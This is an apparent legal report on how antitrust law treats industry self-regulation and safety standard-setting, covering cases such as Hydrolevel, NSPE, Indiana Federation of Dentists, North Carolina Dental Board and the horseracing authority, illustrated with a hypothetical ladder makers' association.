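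According to the Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a question to ASME about time delays, worded to get an unfavourable answer. ASME's staff passed the question to Hardin, who could reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he called the reply "unofficial". Hardin wrote that with a delay there was no positive assurance that the water would stay above the danger point. He left out that a device placed high enough in the boiler would still cut off the fuel in time. An ASME employee signed the letter without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

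Hydrolevel complained in 1972, and the complaint went to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. ASME eventually wrote that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and buyers stayed away. After a 1974 newspaper article about the affair, ASME investigated and commended James for being forthright. James's part in drafting the question came out the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything but the lawsuit for salvage value.

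The companies behind James and Hardin settled, so ASME faced the jury alone and lost. It argued that it should not have to pay for volunteers who had been serving their own employers. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that a standards body is liable for people who appear to speak with its authority, even if they do not intend to benefit it. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, its safest policy would be to know as little as possible about its committees. The ruling gives the staff of a self-regulatory body a reason to check who answers its letters.

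### Phone operators and the eSIM

The GSM Association (GSMA) represents mobile phone operators and writes specifications that phone makers follow. One covers the eSIM, which lets customers download a new operator's profile instead of fitting a new card. This makes switching easier for customers, but an operator may lose some of them. After investigating the GSMA's old procedures for writing specifications for nearly two years, the Justice Department (2019) gave its view of the new ones in a business review letter. According to Fierce Network's *GSMA revamps its eSIM standard to appease DOJ anti-collusion investigation*, the department found that the operators had used a specification that "stacked the deck in their favor".

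The operators already dominated the GSMA's process, so they did not need to pack a meeting. Other mobile firms were members too but had much less say. Light Reading's *Switching Wireless Carriers Might Soon Get a Lot Easier* reported that under the new procedures, one group would write a standard, a separate group would have to approve it, and firms that were not operators would have more input.

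The department said it did not intend to challenge this plan. But according to Next TV's *Justice Ends GSMA eSIM Standards Investigation*, it remained uneasy about standards written in an association controlled by a "single constituency of competitors" and promised to watch closely. The GSMA overstated the result when it called the letter conclusive proof that the agency had found no violation. The department had cleared only the new procedures, and no court ruled on the old ones.

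### What procedure proves

Judges are poorly placed to decide whether plastic conduit is dangerous. Rule admitted that antitrust officials are not much better at it, so they sometimes have to assess a technical reason by the circumstances of the decision. Five safeguards come up repeatedly.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prove | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The body gave the affected firm time to answer before it acted | Northwest's members expelled Pacific without warning |
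| Hearing | The people deciding had to face the evidence against them, and a court has a record to review | At the conduit meeting, few of the steel recruits had the papers they needed to follow the debate |
| Balanced interests | No group with a shared financial interest could decide alone | The operators steered the eSIM specification |
| Written reasons | The body had this reason at the time and did not think of it after the lawsuit | Northwest's minutes left its motive unclear, so the parties argued about it in court |
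| Appeal | Somebody without a stake checked the decision | James chaired the subcommittee that reviewed Hydrolevel's complaint |

Notice, a hearing and written reasons can prevent a lawsuit because, as Pitofsky observed, a hearing may correct a simple mistake before it hurts anyone. He thought the procedure could be cheap and quick, as long as the excluded firm had a chance to rebut the reasons given. Balance on the deciding body matters more than these procedures because it affects what the body is likely to decide as well as how the decision looks afterwards.

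It is also the easiest to fake. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits American standards bodies, has traditionally treated a committee on safety as balanced if no interest group has more than a third of the seats. Under such a rule, a steel company's independent sales agent might count as a distributor, and a sales director's wife as a member of the public. Valentine noted that the fire association's members came from many industries and seemed to have divergent interests until the steel companies organised. A ladder association would have to ask who employs its members and who pays their expenses.

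### Two published checklists

Congress wrote most of these safeguards into the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The act covers bodies that develop voluntary standards through an open process that balances interests, provides due process and appeals, and works by consensus. Courts must judge such a body's standard-setting under the rule of reason. If the body has also notified the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a winning plaintiff can recover only its actual loss. The act does not protect price-fixing, market division, or exchanges of price and cost data that the standard does not reasonably require.

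The act protects members much less than the organisation itself. Its definition of a standards body leaves out the parties that take part, and the limit on damages does not cover companies whose line of business stands to benefit directly from the standard, or the employees they send. If the act had been in force in 1980, Allied would still have owed triple damages. ASME might have owed Hydrolevel only its actual loss, if a court had accepted that a reply written by one interested chairman met the act's conditions. The ladder association would not qualify while its twelve makers decided everything without buyers or safety experts.

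The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors contain a checklist for sustainability standards, which serve goals such as cutting pollution or improving animal welfare. The Commission considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all of these conditions:

- The procedure is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part in choosing the standard.
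- Firms that do not want to take part have no obligation to comply.
- Members may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to do better.
- Members exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Firms that stayed out can adopt the standard later on equal terms.
- Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or its members have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

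A standard that fails one of these conditions needs an individual assessment but is not automatically illegal. The German carmakers would have failed because they promised not to do better than the legal minimum. The washing-machine makers, with more than 90% of sales, would have had to pass the price test in the last condition. Their agreement took the machines with the lowest purchase prices off the market, so they would probably still have needed the exemption they got in 1999.

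The American conditions concern how the body reaches a decision, while half of the European ones concern what members may do afterwards. The carmakers would have failed the European conditions however fairly they had run their meetings. The American conditions are better at detecting problems in a meeting like the one on plastic conduit, where any interested competitor could take part but one side brought more people.

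### Open doors and collective power

When AP turned newspapers away, some of them bought news from its competitors, and the trial court found that the restrictions had helped rival news agencies grow to some extent. Admitting everyone would have been fairer to the newspapers but harder on the agencies. The same trade-off affects any self-regulatory body. Open membership answers the complaint that the members are shutting out a rival, but each rival that joins leaves buyers with one fewer alternative if the body makes a bad rule.

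Suppose buyers want 10 million ladders a year and an association tells its members to sell 10% fewer. If the members have 30% of sales, they sell 300,000 fewer ladders, and outside makers can replace those by selling about 4% more. If the members have 90%, outsiders must replace 900,000 ladders when they now sell only a million, so they would have to nearly double their output. If every maker and importer has joined, no outsiders are left to replace the lost sales. Rule considered collusion a greater danger than exclusion, and made the same point about a hospital whose staff doctors turn a colleague away. Patients hardly suffer if several other hospitals nearby can hire him.

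An association that kept out a few competitors for the sake of competition would give them the same complaint that was once made against AP. It can instead open its membership and require less of its members. An importer could help write the strength test, and use it without joining, while each firm decided for itself whether to sell ladders that fail. The European conditions work in much the same way. A body that attracts more than a fifth of the market can meet them only if its standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality.

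Admitting buyers helps in a different way, since it adds votes without removing a competitor. Hardware chains would normally oppose a rule that made ladders more expensive, but they might not bother if every chain faced the same increase and could pass it on to customers.

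## What government involvement protects

The protection firms get from government involvement depends on what officials have the power to do and actually do, and many kinds of involvement protect firms less than they expect. An inspector from the state labour department has been sitting in on the ladder association's meetings, but his presence doesn't make the code partly the state's own, as the twelve makers may hope.

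### Officials who knew and approved

In 1933 the federal government wanted prices to rise. The National Industrial Recovery Act let trade associations write codes for their industries, and it exempted firms from the antitrust laws if they followed a code the president had approved. In the Midwest, small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline were still selling it cheaply and pushing down prices. In 1935 the region's large oil companies agreed to buy up the surplus, each from particular small refiners known as its "dancing partners."

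When the government prosecuted, the companies argued that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Congress had set a formal procedure for exemptions. The companies had not obtained one for this programme, and officials could not grant one by knowingly overlooking the buying. The Court added that even formal approval would have ended with the Recovery Act, which it had struck down in May 1935, and the buying continued after that.

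Informal approval can still help a little, since a body that invites officials to its meetings is not hiding those meetings. But it is not a defence. The sugar refiners lost their case even though they had also discussed their code with Justice Department officials.

### Asking for a law

The ladder makers could ask the legislature to ban weak ladders instead of agreeing among themselves to ban them. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to lobby together, even if they want a law that will hurt a rival. Railroads had run a misleading publicity campaign against long-distance truckers and persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued and lost. If the legislature bans weak ladders, an importer who can no longer sell them has no antitrust claim against the makers for seeking the ban.

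The makers may not pressure the legislature to agree by refusing to sell ladders in the state. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., tried a similar tactic in 1983. Much of their income came from defending poor people at the city's expense, for $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it, and they agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. Within weeks the city raised the rate to $35 for all work.

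In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court condemned the lawyers' boycott per se. In the railroad case, the governor's veto harmed the truckers, and the railroads had only requested it. Here the lawyers harmed the city directly by withholding their services to force up the price. An administrative judge at the FTC had wanted to dismiss the case because officials of the city, the supposed victim, thought the outcome was good. The commission disagreed, and the officials' approval did not change the result in the Supreme Court.

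### A letter from the Justice Department

Officials can also review a plan in advance, as the Justice Department did in its business review letters to the independent television stations and the GSM Association. The department reviews only conduct that has not started. It may change its mind, but according to its regulation on these letters, it has never brought a criminal case over a plan it had cleared after full disclosure. A letter therefore removes most of the risk of federal prosecution or a federal lawsuit, but does not reduce the risk from states and customers.

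The department's letters and the FTC's advisory opinions also often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, but the agencies can respond faster. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, they promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. On 4 April the department cleared a plan by McKesson, Cardinal Health and three other distributors to work together on getting masks and gowns to hospitals. That July it let six drug makers share information about their capacity to manufacture antibody treatments, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices.

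Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, cites the pandemic letters as evidence that the procedure can work quickly. They are good evidence, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The distributors were already working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the need was obvious, and the arrangements were temporary. An association that revised its safety rules every few months would have to return to the department each time, probably without an emergency to give its request priority.

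### Registered research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private plaintiffs. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984, widened it to joint production in 1993, and extended it to standards bodies through the 2004 act. Like a standards body, a qualifying research venture is judged under the rule of reason in every case, and it owes only single damages if its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. With single damages, the hardware chain that lost $2 million to the ladder code would collect $2 million instead of $6 million.

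The act leaves out the agreements members would most like to protect. Like the 2004 act, it excludes needless exchanges of prices or costs and, generally, agreements on marketing the members' products. It also excludes promises by members to limit their own separate research, unless they need those limits to stop misuse of one another's secrets. The American carmakers' joint work on exhaust devices might have qualified, but not an agreement on when to install them.

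A venture also needs a written agreement. Just Security points out that the notice procedure therefore suits AI researchers poorly, because they may need to warn one another quickly and seldom have time to draw up a contract.

### A state that stands behind the rule

State law can remove antitrust liability. In the 1940 season, California required each raisin grower to hand over 70% of the crop to committees that controlled its sale, to raise prices. Growers who privately agreed to do this would have broken antitrust law. But a state commission had approved the plan under a state statute, and in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid a state to restrict competition in this way. It also warned that a state cannot simply authorise private firms to violate the act.

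The Court set a more exact test for antitrust immunity in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers to file price schedules and wholesalers to charge the filed prices. To be immune, the restraint had to be a clearly expressed state policy, and it was. The state also had to supervise it actively, meaning that public officials review the private parties' particular decisions and can veto or change them. California did not set the prices, check whether they were reasonable, or review them when the market changed, so the scheme was not immune.

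Private conduct gets antitrust immunity only if officials use their powers to supervise it. In 1992 the Court considered insurers that had jointly set fees through private rating bureaus. State regulators could reject the fees, but in some states they had done little more than check the arithmetic. The Court held that the mere possibility of a veto did not amount to supervision. Pitofsky later quoted the Court's statement in the Indiana dentists case that collusion with a purpose "consistent with state policy" gets immunity only under active supervision.

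A case about dentists then tested whether a public body also needs a supervisor. North Carolina licenses dentists through its State Board of Dental Examiners, an official agency with eight members. Dentists elect six practising dentists, hygienists elect one hygienist, and the governor appoints one member to represent consumers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in the years at issue had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

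Around 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth in salons and at shopping-mall kiosks for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board. Most were worried about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on its official letterhead, telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop and often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also wrote to mall operators, suggesting they consider evicting the kiosks. The whiteners left the market. State law did not mention teeth whitening, and the board never asked a judge whether it counted as dentistry, although it could have.

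In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a state board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates must meet the supervision requirement, as a private association must. The board had argued that it was the state and needed no supervisor. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that professional ethics and self-interest can blend in ways that even the professionals don't notice. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not only the procedure behind it, and must not work in the same market. North Carolina had no such supervisor, and the board did not claim otherwise.

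Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the board was plainly a state agency, that the state had regulated dentistry in much this way since the nineteenth century, and that nobody could tell how many dentists were enough to control a board. His last point still troubles state legislatures, because the majority did not give a number. But under the decision, a state can either put people from outside the trade in charge or have an official review the board's decisions and overturn the bad ones.

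The labour inspector's involvement does not protect the ladder association from antitrust law. To be protected, the association would need the legislature to pass a law clearly meant to have the makers keep weak ladders off the market, and the inspector would have to review each exclusion and be able to reverse it.

### The truck makers and California

Firms may also sign a contract with a state. In 2023 the biggest American makers of heavy trucks and engines, and their trade association, signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California's air regulator. The regulator relaxed some of its nitrogen oxide rules and promised at least four years' notice of new ones. In return, the makers promised to meet California's rules, including its sales targets for zero-emission trucks, even if somebody successfully challenged the state's power to impose them.

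The FTC investigated the partnership in 2025 as a possible agreement among rivals to sell fewer diesel trucks. That August, Daimler, International, Paccar, Volvo and the trade association assured the commission in writing that they considered the partnership unenforceable and would not make another like it, and the FTC closed its investigation. Because there was no judgment or consent decree, the partnership was neither condemned nor upheld in this report's sense.

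The makers would have had a respectable defence. The state, not a private committee, wrote the emission rules, and each maker could say that it had made a promise to California and none to its rivals. The weak point was the promise to comply whatever happened to the rules. Under *Parker*, a state's own law displaces the Sherman Act. In June 2025 Congress cancelled the federal permission behind California's truck rules, after which the sales targets depended on a contract that nearly the whole industry had signed. The Justice Department had investigated a similar understanding between California and four carmakers in 2019 and dropped the matter a few months later, so enforcers' attitudes to such agreements can change considerably. California went on to sue the four truck makers for breaking the contract.

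### Regulators in Washington

A federal statute can displace antitrust law without mentioning it, if a federal agency regulates the same conduct closely enough. The Supreme Court has developed this rule mostly in cases about the securities business, where private bodies have policed their own members under a federal statute since the 1930s.

Harold Silver, a dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and refused to tell him why. The exchange argued that Congress had given it the job of policing its members. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court accepted this but held that the statute displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the statute work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the exchange's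 rules but not its decision to cut off a particular dealer, so an antitrust court was the only check on that decision. The exchange could not justify the decision because it had denied Silver notice and a hearing. Congress has since given the SEC the power to review such decisions.

By contrast, the Court ordered the dismissal of *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), in which sixty investors alleged that ten big banks had agreed on how to sell shares in newly listed technology companies. To get popular shares, a buyer supposedly had to promise to buy more later at rising prices, pay inflated commissions, or take less attractive shares as well. The Court reasoned that the SEC had power over all of this conduct and was using it, and that antitrust lawsuits might subject the banks to conflicting requirements.

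The SEC had not approved the alleged practices, and the Court assumed that the agency disapproved of them and always would. But banks may lawfully discuss many things with investors before a share sale, and the difference between a permitted conversation and a forbidden one is slight. Juries in different cities, awarding triple damages, might deter banks from having permitted conversations. Investors could still sue under the securities laws.

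Trades outside finance will find this hard to copy. A federal agency also oversees the safety of consumer products, including ladders, but it does not supervise what the ladder association tells its members. An antitrust judgment against the association would probably not contradict any of the agency's orders.

### Agreements that the government sponsors

Congress can also write an exemption directly. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or an official acting for the president, bring competitors together in a "voluntary agreement" to meet a threat to national defence, which the act defines to include emergency preparedness. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the head of the FTC, that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement lapses after five years unless the government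 renews it. A participant later sued or prosecuted under antitrust law has a complete defence if it proves that it was carrying out the agreement, unless it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

Competitors can't start such an agreement on their own, and the procedure is slow. FEMA's pandemic agreement under section 708, which covered making and distributing medical supplies, took effect in August 2020, more than four months after the Justice Department's letter to the distributors. The distributors therefore had only the letter's weaker protection in the months when they needed protection most.

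Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is permanent. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but the service had earlier listed section 708 among four provisions that the expiry date does not affect.

By contrast, companies can use the exemption for sharing news of computer attacks without a sponsor or advance finding, but they can't count on it lasting. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure has extended it from the end of September to 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035. A company deciding in early December whether to join a sharing scheme can be sure of the exemption for only a few more days.

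### Too much power for a private body

A body that gets strong protection from government usually gets public power too, and the Constitution limits how much of that power Congress may give to private people. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal producers, together with most of the miners, set wages and hours for everyone else. The Court objected to giving such power to people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. The antitrust cases about standards committees reflect a similar concern. A private body may still help a federal agency if the agency keeps the final authority to approve, reject or modify what the body does, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

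Horse racing has produced the sharpest disagreement about what this requires. In 2020 Congress put the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, in charge of doping and racetrack safety nationwide, with the FTC overseeing it. At first the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the commission told them it could not question the authority's judgement. The Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change or cancel any of the authority's rules. The appeals courts that have considered the amended law agree that this fixed the problem with rule-writing.

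Courts disagree about the authority's power to punish. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The authority and its contractor can open an investigation, demand records, search a barn, fine its owner and seek an injunction in court, all without asking the FTC. The commission can reverse a fine afterwards, but by then the investigation and any search have already happened, and the penalty normally applies during the appeal. In one case, investigators fined a veterinarian $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months because he had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear the case. The Fifth Circuit judges compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts with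 radar guns stop drivers and write speeding tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It reasoned that the authority lacks the final say over either rules or enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) adds that the court relied on the FTC's power to limit enforcement by writing rules about it. That argument is stronger than the radar-gun comparison suggests, because the FTC could write a rule requiring its consent before any search. But the FTC had not done so, and the Fifth Circuit was concerned with what the authority could do until then. Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision,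 and the Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold.

The older model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that every American brokerage firm dealing with the public must join. It writes the rules for more than 3,000 competing firms and can fine them or bar their staff. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that it can do this without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the arrangement into a statute and the SEC supervises it. The SEC can change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. It can also enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors or withdraw its registration. The Fifth Circuit noted that the FTC has none of these last three powers over the racing authority.

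FINRA has still lost one important argument. It tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage that it accused of taking more than $54 million from customers in excessive fees. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because the firm would have to close, and a later victory before the SEC could not bring it back. FINRA changed its rules in response. In April 2026 a trial judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's challenge, largely because the SEC can review nearly everything FINRA does. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that the firm will appeal.

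Review can also take so long that the right to it is worth little. FINRA barred Frank Black, the owner of a North Carolina brokerage, from the business for life. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and stayed barred until December 2023, when the SEC set the ban aside, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina in *Black v. SEC* (2026).

Antitrust law and the Constitution therefore place similar requirements on a private body with public power. Both require a public official who can overrule it, and the Fifth Circuit would also require that official to be in charge before investigators arrive. If the body fails the constitutional test, its members can also lose their antitrust protection. The Supreme Court indicated this in *Socony-Vacuum* when it said that no approval under the Recovery Act could last longer than the act. If Congress gave the ladder association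 power to ban weak ladders nationwide and a court later struck that law down, the twelve makers would have to defend any ban they kept enforcing as an ordinary agreement among competitors.

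## Whether the safety reason is accepted and believed

If the ladder makers get no protection from the state, they have to defend their ban in court, where they would most like to argue that weak ladders kill people. They could be telling the truth and still lose, because a judge may hold that antitrust law does not count safety as a reason for limiting competition, or may accept the reason but find that the ban goes further than safety requires.

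### The engineers who would not bid

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who designed projects such as bridges and factories for a fee. Its code of ethics forbade members to give a client any figure that would let the client compare engineers on price. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

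The government sued in 1972. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society admitted the facts and defended the ban with an argument that ran roughly as follows:

1. Bidding lowers fees, because an engineer who has to bid for work will offer the lowest price possible.
2. Low fees lower quality. Testing and calculation are expensive, and it is easier to specify a wasteful structure than to work out an efficient one.
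3. Low quality endangers the public, who will use buildings designed by the cheapest bidder whatever that bidder's skill.

The argument was plausible. Engineers' fees came to about 5% of construction costs, but their work directly determined 50 to 80% of those costs. Suppose a city building a $20 million bridge saves $200,000 by hiring the cheapest engineer, who skips calculations that would have saved $400,000 worth of steel. The city ends up $200,000 worse off. If the engineer skips a safety check instead, the people on the bridge bear the risk, though they had no say in choosing the engineer.

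The trial court never decided whether bidding had led to dangerous work, and Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, held that it did not need to. The ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so the society's defence relied on the effect that made the ban illegal. The society's claim that low prices ruin quality also contradicted the assumption behind the Sherman Act that competition improves safety and durability as well as price. Stevens accepted that there might be exceptions, but he did not think judges could look for them one trade at a time. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act.

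Stevens therefore called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The society argued that engineers should not compete on price when clients first chose among them, not that its rule made them compete better. Only Congress could make such an exception to the Act, as it had for farm cooperatives and insurers.

The society also pointed out that a federal statute required government agencies to choose engineers in much the same way. Stevens replied that a buyer may decide to ignore price, and a single engineer may refuse to quote one, but sellers may not agree to impose that decision on every buyer. The society compared its ban to the Chicago grain traders' rule, arguing that both restricted only when people could discuss price. Stevens answered that negotiating with one engineer does not replace competition among several.

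The society deleted the ban from its code. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), a retrospective in the society's own magazine, describes the decision as a per se ruling. But Stevens explained the decision in terms of the rule of reason, and the Court has since cited the case as an example of its reluctance to condemn professional rules per se. The precedent is therefore worse for the ladder makers, because the safety defence failed even under the test meant to consider the facts of each trade.

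Stevens left some room for safety rules. He thought deceptively low bids were a proper subject for a code of ethics, and the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against them. In a footnote he accepted that courts had upheld safety limits on how a product is sold, if the limits did not harm competition and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. A ladder association could use those passages to defend a rule against overstating a ladder's strength, but they would help much less in defending a ban on accurately labeled weak ladders.

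### If buildings really fell

Pitofsky and Valentine both repeated a remark by Phillip Areeda, a Harvard professor who wrote the leading antitrust treatise. Areeda thought the Court might have written a somewhat different opinion if it had really believed that competitive bidding would make buildings collapse on their occupants.

Stevens's opinion contains some grounds for doubting the safety reason. He noted that the society had come to allow bidding on some projects at home, and that until 1968 members could bid for work abroad wherever local law or custom required it. If bidding made buildings unsafe, it would presumably have done so abroad too.

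Still, Areeda was guessing about how judges behave. Stevens conceded that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, and he ruled against the society anyway. A trial judge cannot ignore that ruling, even if the danger in a later case is more frightening. But the judge can find that the plaintiff has not shown a substantial harm to competition, or that a safety test helps buyers choose. Either finding lets the judge uphold the industry's rule without saying that safety excused a harm. My guess is that judges who believe in a danger do this fairly often, but nobody can count such cases, because the opinions would read like ordinary ones.

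Pitofsky agreed that parties often raise non-economic defences when they have little else to argue, but thought that refusing to consider any of them "seems to me to go too far". He added that the enforcement agencies did not challenge well-intentioned self-regulation merely because its goal wasn't strictly economic. That gives associations some reassurance, but the agencies' policy does not bind private plaintiffs, such as a hardware chain seeking triple damages.

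### The dentists who withheld x-rays

In the 1970s dental insurers began to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment. To check what a patient needed, they asked dentists to send x-rays with their claims. The Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85% of the state's dentists belonged, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send any. When the association became less enthusiastic for fear of antitrust liability, fewer than 100 dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists to continue the refusal. The federation signed up nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there had to send somebody to the dentist's office or give up checking.

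The federation argued that an x-ray is not enough for a diagnosis, so insurers who relied on one might refuse to pay for care that a patient needed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) unanimously rejected this argument. It failed on the law because the dentists, like the engineers, were claiming that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they asked for. It failed on the facts because the dentists had no evidence that any patient had suffered or that any insurer had made a medical mistake. An insurer's clerks could not refuse a claim because of an x-ray, but could only refer it to a licensed dentist, who could ask for more information.

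The Court also dealt with a problem that Stevens had passed over, that the person who pays may not be the person who gets hurt. An insurer decides how much dental care to pay for, but the patient suffers if it is too little. The Court answered that insurers compete for the business of employers and unions, who want adequate cover for their people. This is a fair answer for dentistry, but it works less well for a bridge, whose users don't hire the engineer. A roofer on his employer's ladder is somewhere in between, since the employer has good reasons to avoid injuries but isn't the one who gets hurt.

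Valentine thought the federation would have had a far better chance if it had defined good and bad dental practice instead of interfering with how insurers controlled costs. For instance, it could have asked members to send a written diagnosis with every x-ray, which would have addressed the stated worry by giving insurers more information.

### Doctors who meant it

The American Medical Association's campaign against chiropractors is the best example of a case in which an association sincerely believed its safety reason and still lost in court. Its ethics rule barred doctors from associating professionally with practitioners whose methods had no scientific basis, and in 1966 it declared chiropractic an unscientific cult. Doctors who followed the rule would not refer patients to chiropractors or work with them. Chester Wilk and several other chiropractors sued in 1976.

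A jury found for the doctors, but in 1983 the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial and allowed the association to raise what lawyers call the patient-care defence. The association had to prove all of the following:

- It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of its members' own patients.
- That concern was objectively reasonable.
- The concern was the dominant motive for the boycott.
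- The association could not have satisfied the concern adequately in a way that limited competition less.

Judge Susan Getzendanner tried the case without a jury and ruled in 1987. She found that the doctors' concern was genuine and was their dominant motive, even though the record contained many references to chiropractors as competitors. But the association also had to prove that the concern had stayed reasonable throughout the boycott, which lasted until 1980, and it failed to do so. Witnesses on both sides testified that some chiropractic treatments worked, and the association knew that the profession had begun to change in the early 1970s. She also found that the association could have tried to educate the public instead, and that it had no evidence that public education had failed or was beyond its means. The Seventh Circuit affirmed her decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*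 (1990).

A safety body should keep reviewing its rules, because a rule that was reasonable when adopted can become unreasonable as the evidence changes. It should try advice before a boycott, or at least be able to explain why advice would not work. The 1983 opinion also limited the defence to concern for patients whom doctors were treating, so concern for the health of the general public did not count, however well founded. That limit would hurt the ladder makers, because their customers are not patients.

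### Universities that agreed on scholarships

No appeals court has been more receptive to a social purpose than the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to base scholarships only on financial need. When more than one of them admitted the same student, they met each spring to decide how much the family should pay, so the student could not use one university's offer to get a better one from another. The Justice Department sued in 1991, and the Ivy League universities signed a consent decree, while MIT went to trial and lost.

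MIT argued that the agreement preserved aid money for students who could not otherwise afford to attend. Suppose a university has $60,000 to give away, and two poor applicants need $30,000 each. If it has to spend $30,000 outbidding a rival for a strong student from a rich family, it can help only one of them. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial under the full rule of reason and told the trial judge to pay more attention to this argument. It distinguished the earlier Supreme Court cases because the engineers and dentists had claimed that customers choose badly, whereas MIT claimed that its agreement gave needy students a choice they would not otherwise have.

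The parties settled before the new trial, so no court decided whether MIT's defence was good enough. Congress then let colleges agree to award aid only on need, under an antitrust exemption that lapsed in 2022. The ladder makers would find the Third Circuit's reasoning hard to use, because they would have to identify buyers who have more ladders to choose from as a result of the ban, and it is hard to think of any.

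### Alston, and safety as something people buy

The NCAA argued in *Alston* that the Supreme Court should treat it leniently because it existed to serve education and not to make money. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that the Court had regularly refused such requests from parties who said their restraints "serve uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition". He cited the engineers' case and told the NCAA to take its request to Congress. NSPE reads the decision the same way.

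*Alston* does not overrule *Brown University*, which a court could still follow where an agreement really gives consumers more choice. But after *Alston*, MIT's claim to have acted out of charity carries little weight.

The NCAA also argued that fans like college sport partly because the players are amateurs, so limits on pay preserve a product that differs from the professional game. Courts take this kind of argument seriously because it concerns what customers want, though the trial judge accepted it only in part. A safety reason can also concern what customers want. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple's tight control over iPhone apps could help competition, because some people want a more secure phone and choose it over one that runs Google's more open Android system.

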